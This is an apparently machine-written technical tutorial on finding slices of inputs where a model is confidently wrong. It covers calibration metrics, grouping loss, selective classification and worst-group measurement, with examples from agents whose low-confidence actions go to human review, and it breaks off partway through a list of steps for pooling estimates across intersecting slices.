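# Slice discovery: finding the inputs where a model is confident and wrong

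## Confidence, calibration and what an average hides

Slice discovery is the search for kinds of input on which a machine-learning model performs much worse than it does on average. A slice is a subset of inputs defined by a stated rule, such as "X-rays from portable scanners" or "commands that delete a file"; some papers call it a group or subgroup. Confidence is the probability of being right, from 0 to 1, that a system attaches to a prediction. The most troublesome slices are those where the model is often wrong but its confidence stays high, because people who use confidence to decide what to check will tend to miss those errors.

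An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one after another, such as running a command, editing a record or sending a message, and receives the result of each. An agent might predict what each action will do before taking it, and go ahead only if its confidence in the prediction is 0.7 or more. Otherwise, it asks a person to review the action.

A similar system already exists, but it uses a real trial instead of a human reviewer. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with an agent that writes machine-learning programs. Testing a program means training a model, which can take hours. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 497,000 logged runs to read a program and predict what the terminal would show, such as an error, a training log or a final score. When the model's confidence falls below a threshold, the agent runs the program; otherwise, it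 usually continues from the predicted output. There are two exceptions: the agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score, and never runs one that the model predicts will time out. This method cut real execution time by 30 to 40% without a clear loss in the quality of the final solutions.

On 1,700 programs kept out of training, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The match rate varied by outcome, from 86.8% for programs that ran cleanly to 76.0% for programs that crashed and 46.1% for the 81 that timed out or stopped early. Ko and colleagues offer a plausible reason: a syntax error is visible in the code, whereas running time has to be estimated from the size of the model, the data and the training schedule. These accuracies are reported without mean confidence, so we can't tell whether the predictor was overconfident about timeouts or just bad at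 predicting them. A gate also can't use slices based on outcome, because nobody knows the outcome in advance. It needs slices that are visible before the action, such as the stage of work, where the match rate was 83.2% for programs that improved a working solution and 72.3% for attempts at debugging.

### What an agent predicts

An agent's environment is what it acts in, such as a website, a codebase or a customer-service database. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, which the agent usually sees only in part. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations on one task. *R-WoM* (2025), a paper on agents that operate computers, also includes the reasoning that the model writes before each action. An action type is the kind of operation, such as reading a file or deleting a record, regardless of which file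 or record is involved.

A consequence prediction is a forecast, made before acting, of the state an action will produce. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example from mail-server configuration. One version of a model correctly predicted that changing the routing table would fail because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the table, so the model changed the recipient settings instead. Training on such predictions raised their accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3% on trajectories from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

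In a paper, "confidence" may refer to confidence that an action will have the predicted consequence, that an answer to a question is right, or that the whole task will succeed. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that simulates the page each candidate action would lead to. A judge model then gives each simulated result a "confidence score" of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the agent revises its proposals if every candidate scores below a threshold. The score measures how far the action would go toward completing the task. An accurate forecast of a useless click would score 0, so the score is not the probability that the forecast is right.

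### Measuring confidence against outcomes

Each prediction i has a confidence cᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator has to define "right". Ko and colleagues accepted a predicted score within 5% of the real one, and used a second language model to judge whether the predicted terminal output matched the real output. The confidence and the outcome must also refer to the same claim. In MLE-World, the confidence applies to the predicted type of error (or its absence), which was correct 86.4% of the time, not to the full terminal output, which matched less often.

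A system is calibrated if, among predictions with confidence p, a share p is right:

P(y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and reports that a 110-layer image classifier had a mean confidence well above its accuracy. An older five-layer network was less accurate, but its mean confidence was close to its accuracy.

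To check calibration on real data, an analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and computes the accuracy and mean confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence, and for a calibrated system the points lie on the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so it is easy to read too much into a bin that is nearly empty.

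Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n predictions in all and |B| of them in bin B,

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − mean confidence(B)|, summed over the bins.

ECE averages confidence and accuracy within each bin before taking the absolute difference between them, so overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. Its value also depends on the number and placement of the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the choice of bins can even change which of two methods looks better. There are many alternatives to ECE, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts 82 major calibration metrics.

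The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better, and a system can lower it both by being calibrated and by giving its right predictions higher confidence than its wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the second of these abilities. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

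AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0), with ties counting one half.

An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones no better than chance. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. Conversely, Lin and colleagues point out that a system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish good predictions from bad.

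For a slice S, the basic quantity is the confidence gap:

gap(S) = mean confidence in S − accuracy in S.

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Some authors subtract the other way round; the figures here follow this convention throughout.

### One confidence level, two kinds of action

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 consequence predictions, each with confidence 0.8. It is right on 475 of the 500 predictions about reading files and 325 of the 500 about deleting files. Because all the predictions have the same confidence, the reliability diagram has a single point. The table shows that point before and after splitting the predictions by action type.

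| Predictions | Number | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the split** | | | | | |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| **After the split** | | | | | |
| Reading files | 500 | 475 | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Deleting files | 500 | 325 | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 |

Before the split, the point lies on the diagonal and ECE is zero. After it, the point for reading lies 0.15 above the diagonal because the agent is underconfident, and the point for deleting lies 0.15 below because it is overconfident. The two slices are the same size, so the errors cancel when the slices are combined.

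If a reviewer checks only predictions with confidence below 0.7, none go to review, and all 175 wrong forecasts about deletions pass. Raising the threshold to 0.85 sends the reviewer all 1,000 predictions, 800 of which are correct. No threshold does better, because the confidence carries no information about which predictions will fail (AUROC is 0.5). If the agent had instead reported 0.95 for reads and 0.65 for deletions, the original threshold of 0.7 would have sent only the deletions to review, catching 175 of the 200 errors. AUROC would have been about 0.73, but ECE would have been zero in both cases.

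The Brier score does reflect the difference, since it is 0.16 with the flat confidence of 0.8 and 0.1375 with the two separate values. The excess of 0.0225 is the grouping loss, the part of the Brier score due to differences in accuracy among inputs that share the same confidence. But someone who sees only the 0.16 cannot tell that part of it was avoidable, or that deletions caused that part.

Ordinary recalibration would not help either. It usually passes each confidence through a correcting function, and Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a version with a single adjustable parameter, works surprisingly well on most of the datasets they tried. But a function of confidence alone must give reads and deletions the same new value, since both start at 0.8. Setting that value to 0.65 would fix the deletions but leave the reads underconfident by 0.30, so the correction also needs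 the type of action as an input.

Errors in real data will rarely cancel this neatly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, simulated a less tidy case with 10,000 points in three clusters. The confidence was right in one cluster, too high in another and too low in the third, by one unit on the log-odds scale. At a confidence of 0.8, the true rates were therefore about 0.80, 0.60 and 0.92. The overall reliability diagram still looked close to calibrated, though the diagrams for the separate clusters showed the errors clearly. They also tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. Some pairs of model and dataset had much the same bias everywhere, while others had regions of marked over- and underconfidence.

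Averages can hide miscalibration in agents too, though the clearest figures concern task success rather than consequences. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by looking up articles, and after each step asked it for the probability that its final answer would be correct. The calibration error was 0.125 when all steps were pooled, but the confidence gap rose at every step, from −0.166 at the first to +0.320 at the sixth. The last figure is rough because only 15 of the 300 runs lasted six steps.

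### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Language models do not all produce confidence in the same way, and three sources are common.

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Ko and colleagues trained their model to begin each prediction with a single token for the type of error, chosen from 82 labels, including one for "no error". They used the probability of the most likely label as the model's confidence. This method is less reliable for free text, because the probability of one answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

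Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires only the model's output. The user runs the same query several times and calculates the share of runs that give the most common answer, which takes several times as much compute as a single run. Agreement is harder to define for actions because, as Lin and colleagues note, two different database queries may return the same result, and two identical calls may return different results if the environment has changed in between.

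Stated confidence is the confidence level a model outputs when prompted for one. It takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, so it is convenient for agents built on commercial services. But the numbers tend to be high and round, and they depend on the wording of the question.

All three can produce the flat 0.8 in the example, and the split by action type works the same way for each. The auditor needs a log that records the confidence, the outcome and a description of the input for each prediction.

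### Three tasks for an audit

The simplest task is to measure slices listed in advance. For an agent, these would be action types, tools, environments and stages of a task. The auditor computes the confidence gap in each slice, as in the table above. The auditor may also require approximate calibration within every slice in a declared family of overlapping slices, a standard called multicalibration.

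A list of slices contains only those its author thought of. For example, file deletions may go wrong only in folders that another program is synchronising, and nobody would think to list that slice until a deletion there had gone wrong. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches the data for coherent slices on which the model does badly, without being given the slices in advance. Some methods look for high error and others for overconfidence, so they may find different slices.

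Any slice that a search returns has to be confirmed, because a search through enough slices will find a bad one by luck. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes every prediction with confidence 0.8, the chance that 32 or fewer are right in a slice of 50 is about 0.6%. That would be a gap of at least 0.16 between confidence and accuracy, and an algorithm that examines 200 such slices will find roughly one on average. The gap for deletions in the worked example is slightly smaller, but it is measured on 500 predictions and is more than eight standard errors from zero.

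## What makes a slice's failure silent

A slice fails silently when the model's predictions on it are often wrong but too confident to trigger a check. Several other problems look similar in a log but need different fixes.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A slice can have a high error rate, a positive confidence gap, many errors above the review threshold, or confidence that doesn't rank right predictions above wrong ones (an AUROC near 0.5). It may have some of these properties without the others.

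Suppose an agent makes 100 predictions about the consequences of each of four types of action, and a person reviews every prediction with confidence below 0.9. Every prediction about renaming files has confidence exactly 0.80. For each of the other three types, confidence varies around that type's mean but stays on one side of 0.9, and correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

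| Action type | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Errors | Errors that skip review | Confidence ranks right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Editing text | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.09 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Sending messages | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Renaming files | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 20 | 0 | No |

The running tests slice has the most errors, but they are not silent, because all 100 predictions go to the reviewer. An algorithm that looks for high error would rank this slice first, while one that looks for overconfidence would not flag it.

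The model is overconfident on the text-editing slice. At a confidence of 0.99, it should make one error in 100, but it makes ten. However, even a calibrated model can be wrong up to 10% of the time on predictions above 0.9, so anyone who chose that threshold has already accepted an error rate this high. The silent failure is in the message-sending slice, where the model's mean confidence implies 5 errors but it makes 30, and the reviewer sees none of them.

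Whether a failure is silent depends on the threshold as well as the slice. With a threshold of 0.98, most predictions about messages would go to review. The silent failure would then be in predictions about editing text, with an error rate of nearly 10% where a calibrated system would have at most 2%. Small changes in confidence near a threshold can also have large effects. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model's confidence scores to harder maths problems, which lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With a threshold of 0.9, the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73.0% to zero.

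The confidence gap of a whole slice can also miss a silent failure. Imagine a slice where half the predictions have confidence 0.95, the other half have 0.45, and both halves are right 70% of the time. The mean confidence is 0.70 and the gap is zero, yet 30% of the predictions that skip review are wrong. An auditor should therefore also compute the error rate above the threshold t,

P(y = 0 | input in S, c ≥ t),

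and the number of predictions behind it.

When the model renames files, its confidence is calibrated, but no confidence threshold separates its errors from its successes, as in the earlier example of reading and deleting files. Whether anyone could separate them better depends on what other information is available before the files are renamed.

### Noise, grouping loss and mapping error

For each prediction, let m be the probability that it is right given everything visible before the outcome. Let q be the share of right predictions among all those with the same confidence c. The Brier score then splits into three averages:

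Brier = mean of m(1 − m) + mean of (m − q)² + mean of (q − c)².

The first term is outcome noise, the uncertainty that remains when the forecaster uses everything visible. The second is grouping loss, as defined earlier. The third is mapping error, the mismatch between a confidence level and the accuracy at that level. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) takes this decomposition from earlier statistical work and calls the third term calibration loss. Dey and colleagues restate the decomposition for language models.

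The formula comes from writing the error y − c as (y − m) + (m − q) + (q − c) and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because y averages to m for each kind of input, and m averages to q at each confidence level.

In the earlier example of reading and deleting files, m is 0.95 for reads and 0.65 for deletions, while q and c are both 0.8. The noise is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, which is 0.1375. The grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225 for both action types, and the mapping error is zero. The three terms add up to the Brier score of 0.16.

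Recalibration must give reads and deletions the same new value v, which makes the Brier score

0.1375 + 0.0225 + (0.8 − v)².

Only the last term depends on v, and it is already zero at v = 0.8. For any data, relabeling the groups can change only the last term, because it changes neither m nor how the original confidence groups the predictions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a one-to-one remapping leaves grouping loss unchanged, but merging different confidence levels can increase it. For example, if predictions at 0.7 and 0.9 are calibrated and equally common, moving them all to 0.8 adds 0.01 to the grouping loss.

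How much of the loss counts as noise and how much as grouping loss depends on what the agent can see. Suppose the 175 wrong forecasts about deletions were exactly those for folders that another program was synchronising. If the agent can see which folders are synchronising, m is 0 for those deletions and 1 for the rest. The noise falls from 0.1375 to about 0.024 and the grouping loss rises to about 0.136, although the agent's predictions and Brier score are unchanged. The 0.0225 found by splitting on action type was therefore only a lower bound on the grouping loss, and a finer split can raise that bound.

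In an extreme case from Dey and colleagues, a language model answers every question with confidence 0.9, 80% of the answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The Brier score is 0.17. Remapping 0.9 to 0.8 removes a mapping error of 0.01 and brings ECE to zero, but the answers that confuse minutes with hours are still all wrong. If these answers can be identified from the input, the noise is zero and the remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss. After remapping, the confidence gap is +0.8 on the wrong answers and −0.2 on the others.

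The examples of reading and deleting files, confusing minutes with hours, and renaming files (in the table) all have an accuracy of 0.80, a constant confidence of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.16. In the first example, about a seventh of that score is avoidable using the action type. In the second, all of it is avoidable. For renaming files, nobody can tell how much is avoidable without looking at more features of the input.

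Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated grouping loss in real models. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, used a decision tree on half the data to divide each bin into regions, and measured accuracy in those regions on the other half. They then subtracted the differences that chance and the width of the bins would produce. The result is a lower bound on grouping loss, because accuracy may still vary within a region.

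They ran this on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of common objects. The image classifier ConvNeXt Tiny had a mapping error of 0.017 and an estimated grouping loss of at least 0.036. Recalibration reduced the mapping error to zero but left the grouping loss at 0.039. On ordinary photographs, the team found little or no grouping loss in any model they tested. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern. Its estimated grouping loss was 0.015 on five topics absent from its fine-tuning and zero on the five that were included. So an audit of familiar data may miss substantial grouping loss on unfamiliar data.

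Reducing grouping loss requires information that the confidence score doesn't contain. Dey and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate whether language models' answers were correct from the models' internal activations and answer probabilities. They also fitted an increasing function of the original confidence to approximate that predictor. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the full predictor had a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower than this approximation for all four models tested. On a set of science questions, the advantage was clear for only one of the four.

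### Withholding uncertain predictions

Many systems withhold low-confidence predictions or pass them to a person, which is called selective classification. This usually raises average accuracy, but the benefit can be very uneven.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested it on five datasets where a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. In one, a model checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. For each dataset, Jones and colleagues formed a slice from every combination of correct label and cue, then raised the confidence threshold and measured the accuracy of the remaining predictions.

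The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Raising the confidence threshold until half of all predictions remained increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst slice and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from a photo, the worst slice became less accurate as the threshold rose. On the other three datasets, accuracy in the worst slice sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

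Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin of a prediction, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a log-odds scale, where a 50:50 guess between two answers is zero. Raising the confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero, whether right or wrong. The accuracy of the rest depends on how many confident successes are in the right tail of the margin distribution and how many confident errors are in the left. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

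Suppose three slices have bell-shaped margins with the same spread and accuracies of 84%, 60% and 40%. If we keep only predictions whose absolute margin is above one standard deviation, the accuracies become about 96%, 68% and 32%. Almost no errors in the first slice are confident enough to pass this threshold. In the second, confident errors are nearly half as common as confident correct predictions, and in the third they are about twice as common.

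Training can change these distributions. Jones and colleagues also trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which reduces loss on whichever slice is currently worst. Accuracy then varied much less between slices before any predictions were withheld, and withholding predictions improved accuracy on the worst slice at roughly the rate that abstaining without regard to slices would give. But the method needs slice labels during training, so it can't help with slices that nobody has identified.

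A later test on online comments partly supports this. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model to recognise toxic comments and measured its errors on comments that mention an identity group. With ordinary training, the ECE was 0.013 overall, but 0.087 on the 276 comments that mention white people and 0.144 on the 83 that mention Jewish people. Temperature scaling changed nothing because confidence was already about right on average.

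Withholding the least confident 30% of predictions cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gap in error rate between comments that mention white people and comments with no identity mention fell from 19.9 percentage points to 11.4, whereas on MultiNLI withholding widened the absolute gap. But the relative gap grew: Surana puts the original error rate on comments that mention white people at about four times the background rate, and it works out to more than 15 times after withholding. The model had made the remaining errors with high confidence.

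These estimates are rough. For comments that mention Muslims, the difference was 0.8 points after withholding 20% of predictions and 3.7 points after withholding 30%. With only 247 comments, a few errors could account for that increase. The differences for comments that mention men or women shrank almost to zero.

Surana also found that withholding failed under group DRO. The overall ECE rose to 0.134, and the error rate increased as the system withheld more predictions. This conflicts with the result of Jones and colleagues, whose five datasets included comments from the same collection. The two studies used different models and divided the comments differently, so group DRO may help in one setup and hurt in another. Rechecking the error rate above the threshold after training would show whether it helped.

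### Subtypes missing from training

A slice's failure may also be silent because the training and calibration data contained nothing like it. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on other subtypes. For example, a model might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then be tested on ships. The task is unchanged, because the correct label for a ship is still "vehicle".

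Accuracy was 29 to 40 percentage points lower on unseen subtypes than on seen ones in three of the four groups of datasets, and 7 to 13 points lower on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photos. Mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four groups. For example, a 50-layer network tested on 25 broad ImageNet categories had 91.0% accuracy and 93.4% mean confidence on seen subtypes, but 60.7% accuracy and 82.3% mean confidence on unseen ones. Its confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) therefore rose from about +0.02 to +0.22. Confidence was also less reliable for ranking right predictions above wrong ones on unseen subtypes, with AUROC lower by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets and by 0.05 on iNaturalist.

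The classifiers' confidence fell more in response to poor image quality than to an unfamiliar kind of object in a clear photo. The team blurred or otherwise degraded images of seen subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on unseen subtypes. Confidence dropped by an average of 17.3 points on the degraded images, compared with 9.9 on the unseen subtypes.

Su and colleagues call this pattern silent overconfidence and define it by comparing the fall in accuracy with the fall in confidence. A silent failure also depends on a threshold, so the two are not quite the same. With a mean confidence of 82.3%, many predictions on unseen subtypes would presumably fall below 0.9 and go to review. We can't tell from the reported averages how many errors would still escape review.

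Recalibration on seen subtypes helped only partly. For the 50-layer network on ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced ECE on unseen subtypes from 0.217 to 0.178, compared with 0.014 on seen ones. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes closed most of the difference, but using it requires knowing which inputs come from unseen subtypes. Standard novelty detectors helped little. A threshold on the model's confidence that flagged 5% of seen inputs flagged only 12 to 16% of unseen ones on the three larger benchmarks, and 6% on iNaturalist.

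The number of subtypes seen in training was a better predictor of overconfidence. Categories with few seen subtypes were the most overconfident, while dogs, with 117, stayed calibrated. Across the 25 categories, the rank correlation between number of subtypes and overconfidence was −0.82. When Su and colleagues increased the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of training images fixed, the rise in ECE on unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23. This suggests that the variety of the training data matters, not just the amount.

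All of these were image classifiers, and most were not pretrained on other images. Pretraining reduced the rise in ECE for the 50-layer network from 19.2 points to 12.8. Su and colleagues did not test language models, so it remains open whether an agent that has learned to predict the effects of commands on a few databases would be similarly overconfident about a new database.

### A slice of one

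If a slice can contain a single example, every wrong prediction is a slice. An error made at confidence 0.8 is then a slice with accuracy 0 and a confidence gap of +0.8, while a correct prediction at the same confidence has a gap of −0.2. To bring the gap to zero in every such slice, a system would need confidence 1 whenever it is right and 0 whenever it is wrong. That would require knowing every outcome in advance, so an auditor could fault any realistic system by dividing the data finely enough.

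Two restrictions answer this objection. First, a slice must be describable by a rule that uses only information available before the outcome. This excludes "predictions that turned out to be wrong". If someone predicts a 0.5 chance of heads for each toss of a fair coin, the prediction will be too high for every toss that lands tails, but no rule can identify those tosses beforehand.

The first restriction alone is still hard to meet. Dey and colleagues show that the average error is zero for every possible input only if confidence equals m, the true chance of being right, on all of them. This requires less than knowing every outcome, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individual inputs are impossible in general. They give this as the reason researchers have turned to guarantees for subgroups.

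A slice must also be large enough to recur. A command identified by its exact text and the second at which it ran can be described in advance, but it happens only once. One outcome isn't enough to distinguish a true chance of 0.8 from one of 0.3, and any correction based on it would never apply again. With 200 predictions and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.03, which is small enough to detect the gap of 0.25 for sending messages but not a gap of 0.02.

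Both restrictions leave out some failures. A minimum of 200 predictions excludes an action that an agent takes five times a year, even if a mistake would wipe a database, so rare and dangerous actions need a check that doesn't depend on measured confidence. An auditor can also only describe a slice using information in the log. If the log omits whether another program was synchronising a folder, failed deletions in synchronised folders will look like noise.

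## Measuring slices that are known in advance

An auditor who lists the slices before looking at any results usually measures accuracy and confidence in each one and reports the worst. Because the list comes first, the results can't influence which slices get examined. Slices found by searching the data need stricter tests.

### Three worst-group measures

Taking the worst value over all slices S on the list gives three common measures:

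worst-group accuracy = lowest accuracy(S)

worst-group ECE = highest ECE(S)

worst-group confidence gap = highest gap(S).

Worst-group accuracy ignores confidence. In the earlier table of four action types, accuracy is lowest for running tests, where a reviewer sees every error. The confidence gap is largest for sending messages, where every error skips review. However, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel within a slice, and the worst-group confidence gap then misses them.

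Worst-group ECE avoids much of this cancellation, but it doesn't show the direction of the error. In the example of reading and deleting files, both slices have an ECE of 0.15, although only the deletions, where the agent is overconfident, need more review.

All three measures also don't account for slice size or how serious an error is, and reporting only the worst value leaves out the second-worst slice. Publishing the full table is better, with the number of predictions, the confidence gap and the error rate above the review threshold for each slice.

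Worst-group evaluation draws heavily on work in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases that affect a model's performance. One diagnostic label can cover several visually different conditions. Performance on clinically important subsets differed by up to 20%. Group DRO, the training method described earlier, addresses the same concern by optimising for the worst-performing group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on finding subgroups in medical images, calls Group DRO the canonical worst-group objective.

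### The worst of many noisy estimates

Suppose an agent has a true accuracy of 0.90 in each of 20 slices, and the auditor has 50 predictions per slice. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 0.042. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the measured worst-group accuracy will average 0.90 − 1.87 × 0.042, or about 0.82. The best slice will also look better than it is, and the expected measured difference between best and worst is about 0.16, although the true difference is zero.

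Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects all the common summaries of differences between groups, including the largest deviation from the average and the ratio of best to worst. Noise pushes each of them upwards, and small groups make it worse. For the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

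In the example, the true variance is zero and the expected observed variance is 0.0018. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias.

The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem, because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. In the example, the expected worst accuracy in a resampled data set is about 0.79, even further from the true 0.90. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds of noise when they compute bootstrap intervals for the variance. On a standard income data set, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

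With a fixed list, an auditor can also simulate what chance alone would produce. If all 20 slices have 50 examples and a true accuracy of 0.90, the worst slice will have 11 or more errors 17% of the time, 12 or more 6% of the time, and 13 or more 2% of the time. A worst-group accuracy of 0.78 (11 errors) is therefore unremarkable, while 0.74 (13 errors) is fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

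### ECE in small slices

ECE has an upward bias even in a single slice. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent makes 50 predictions, all with confidence close to 0.9, and the auditor sorts them into ten bins of five. The accuracy in a bin of five can be 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9, so every bin is off by about 0.1 or more, and the expected ECE is about 0.12. With 5,000 predictions and the same ten bins, it would be about 0.01. An auditor who compares the ECE of a small slice with that of the full data set could mistake this difference for miscalibration, and the worst-group ECE will tend to come from the smallest slice.

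Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias with realistic confidence scores. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose scores were distributed like a real image classifier's, and drew 200 predictions at a time. With 15 equal-width bins, the measured calibration error was consistently well above zero. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, so the best-calibrated slices gain the most spurious error.

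Bins with equal numbers of predictions reduced the bias, and two further corrections helped. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The other starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. Roelofs and colleagues found that subtraction worked better for perfectly calibrated models and the second method for miscalibrated ones. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports that subtracting the bias helps most when there are many bins or few predictions, as is the case for most slices. A corrected estimate can be slightly negative, and the auditor should not round it up to zero, because that would bring back some of the bias.

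Formal tests based on uncorrected ECE have the same weakness. They reject well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval for a version of ECE that squares the differences between confidence and accuracy.

The signed confidence gap needs no bins and has no such bias. In the slice of 50, it is zero on average, and its typical size is about 0.03. It is the safer measure for small slices, despite the cancellation.

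### Tied scores

Identical scores can create miscalibration that isn't there. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found this error in a preliminary version of his own study. A deepfake detector gives each video frame a probability of being fake, and Biswas measured whether those probabilities matched the share of frames that were fake. (This is calibration of the label "fake", not of the detector's chance of being right.)

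A program forms bins of equal size by sorting the scores and cutting the sorted list into equal parts. Many sorting routines leave tied scores in their original order. If the file lists all the real frames before the fake ones, tied frames end up in bins that are entirely real or entirely fake.

In one case, recalibration gave every frame a score of 0.838, and 83.0% of the frames were fake. The correct calibration error is the difference between the score and the fraction of fakes, 0.008. But the bins of real frames were each off by 0.838 and the bins of fake frames by 0.162, so the program reported an ECE of 0.268.

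The preliminary version reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance. Biswas corrected the program by adding a tiny random number to each score before sorting, which spreads frames with tied scores randomly across bins. ECE fell by a factor of two to four in every subgroup, and the differences were no longer significant. For age, the worst subgroup's ECE was 0.045 higher than the overall figure, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to +0.062. The frames came from only 70 people, so the study can't rule out a real difference of 0.06.

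Language models tend to output round numbers as confidences, so ties are likely in agent logs too. The simplest remedy is to put all predictions with the same confidence in one bin. In a small slice, this is also better than breaking ties at random, which would still leave noisy bins of five predictions each.

### Intervals and minimum sizes

To put an interval on a slice's confidence gap, the auditor computes confidence minus outcome, cᵢ − yᵢ, for each prediction. The mean of these values is the gap. If s is their standard deviation and n is their number, an approximate 95% interval is

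gap ± 1.96 × s / √n.

If an agent is right on 45 of 50 predictions made at confidence 0.9, the gap is zero and the interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.08. The formula fails when a slice has no errors. If all 50 predictions are right and have the same confidence, s is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval for a proportion works better in this case and puts the accuracy between 0.93 and 1.

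The minimum slice size depends on the gap the auditor wants to detect. At an accuracy of 0.9 and a roughly constant confidence, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 140 predictions, and ±0.02 takes about 860. At an accuracy of 0.7, they take about 320 and 2,000. Slices below the minimum should stay in the table, marked as too small to measure. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people, and in an agent audit, dropping small slices would remove the rarest actions.

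If twenty slices are independent and each has a 95% confidence interval, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Raising the confidence level to 99.75% keeps this chance below 5% but makes each interval about one and a half times as wide.

The formula also assumes that predictions are independent. Frames from one video resemble each other, so Biswas resampled whole people instead of single frames. An agent's predictions within one trajectory share a task and an environment, so an auditor should resample whole trajectories. A slice with 500 predictions from ten trajectories may contain little more information than ten independent predictions.

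### Pooling information across intersecting slices

Slices shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

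Their method estimates performance in each combination partly from related combinations. It has five steps:

1. Compute the ordinary estimate Zₐ, such as accuracy, for each slice a.
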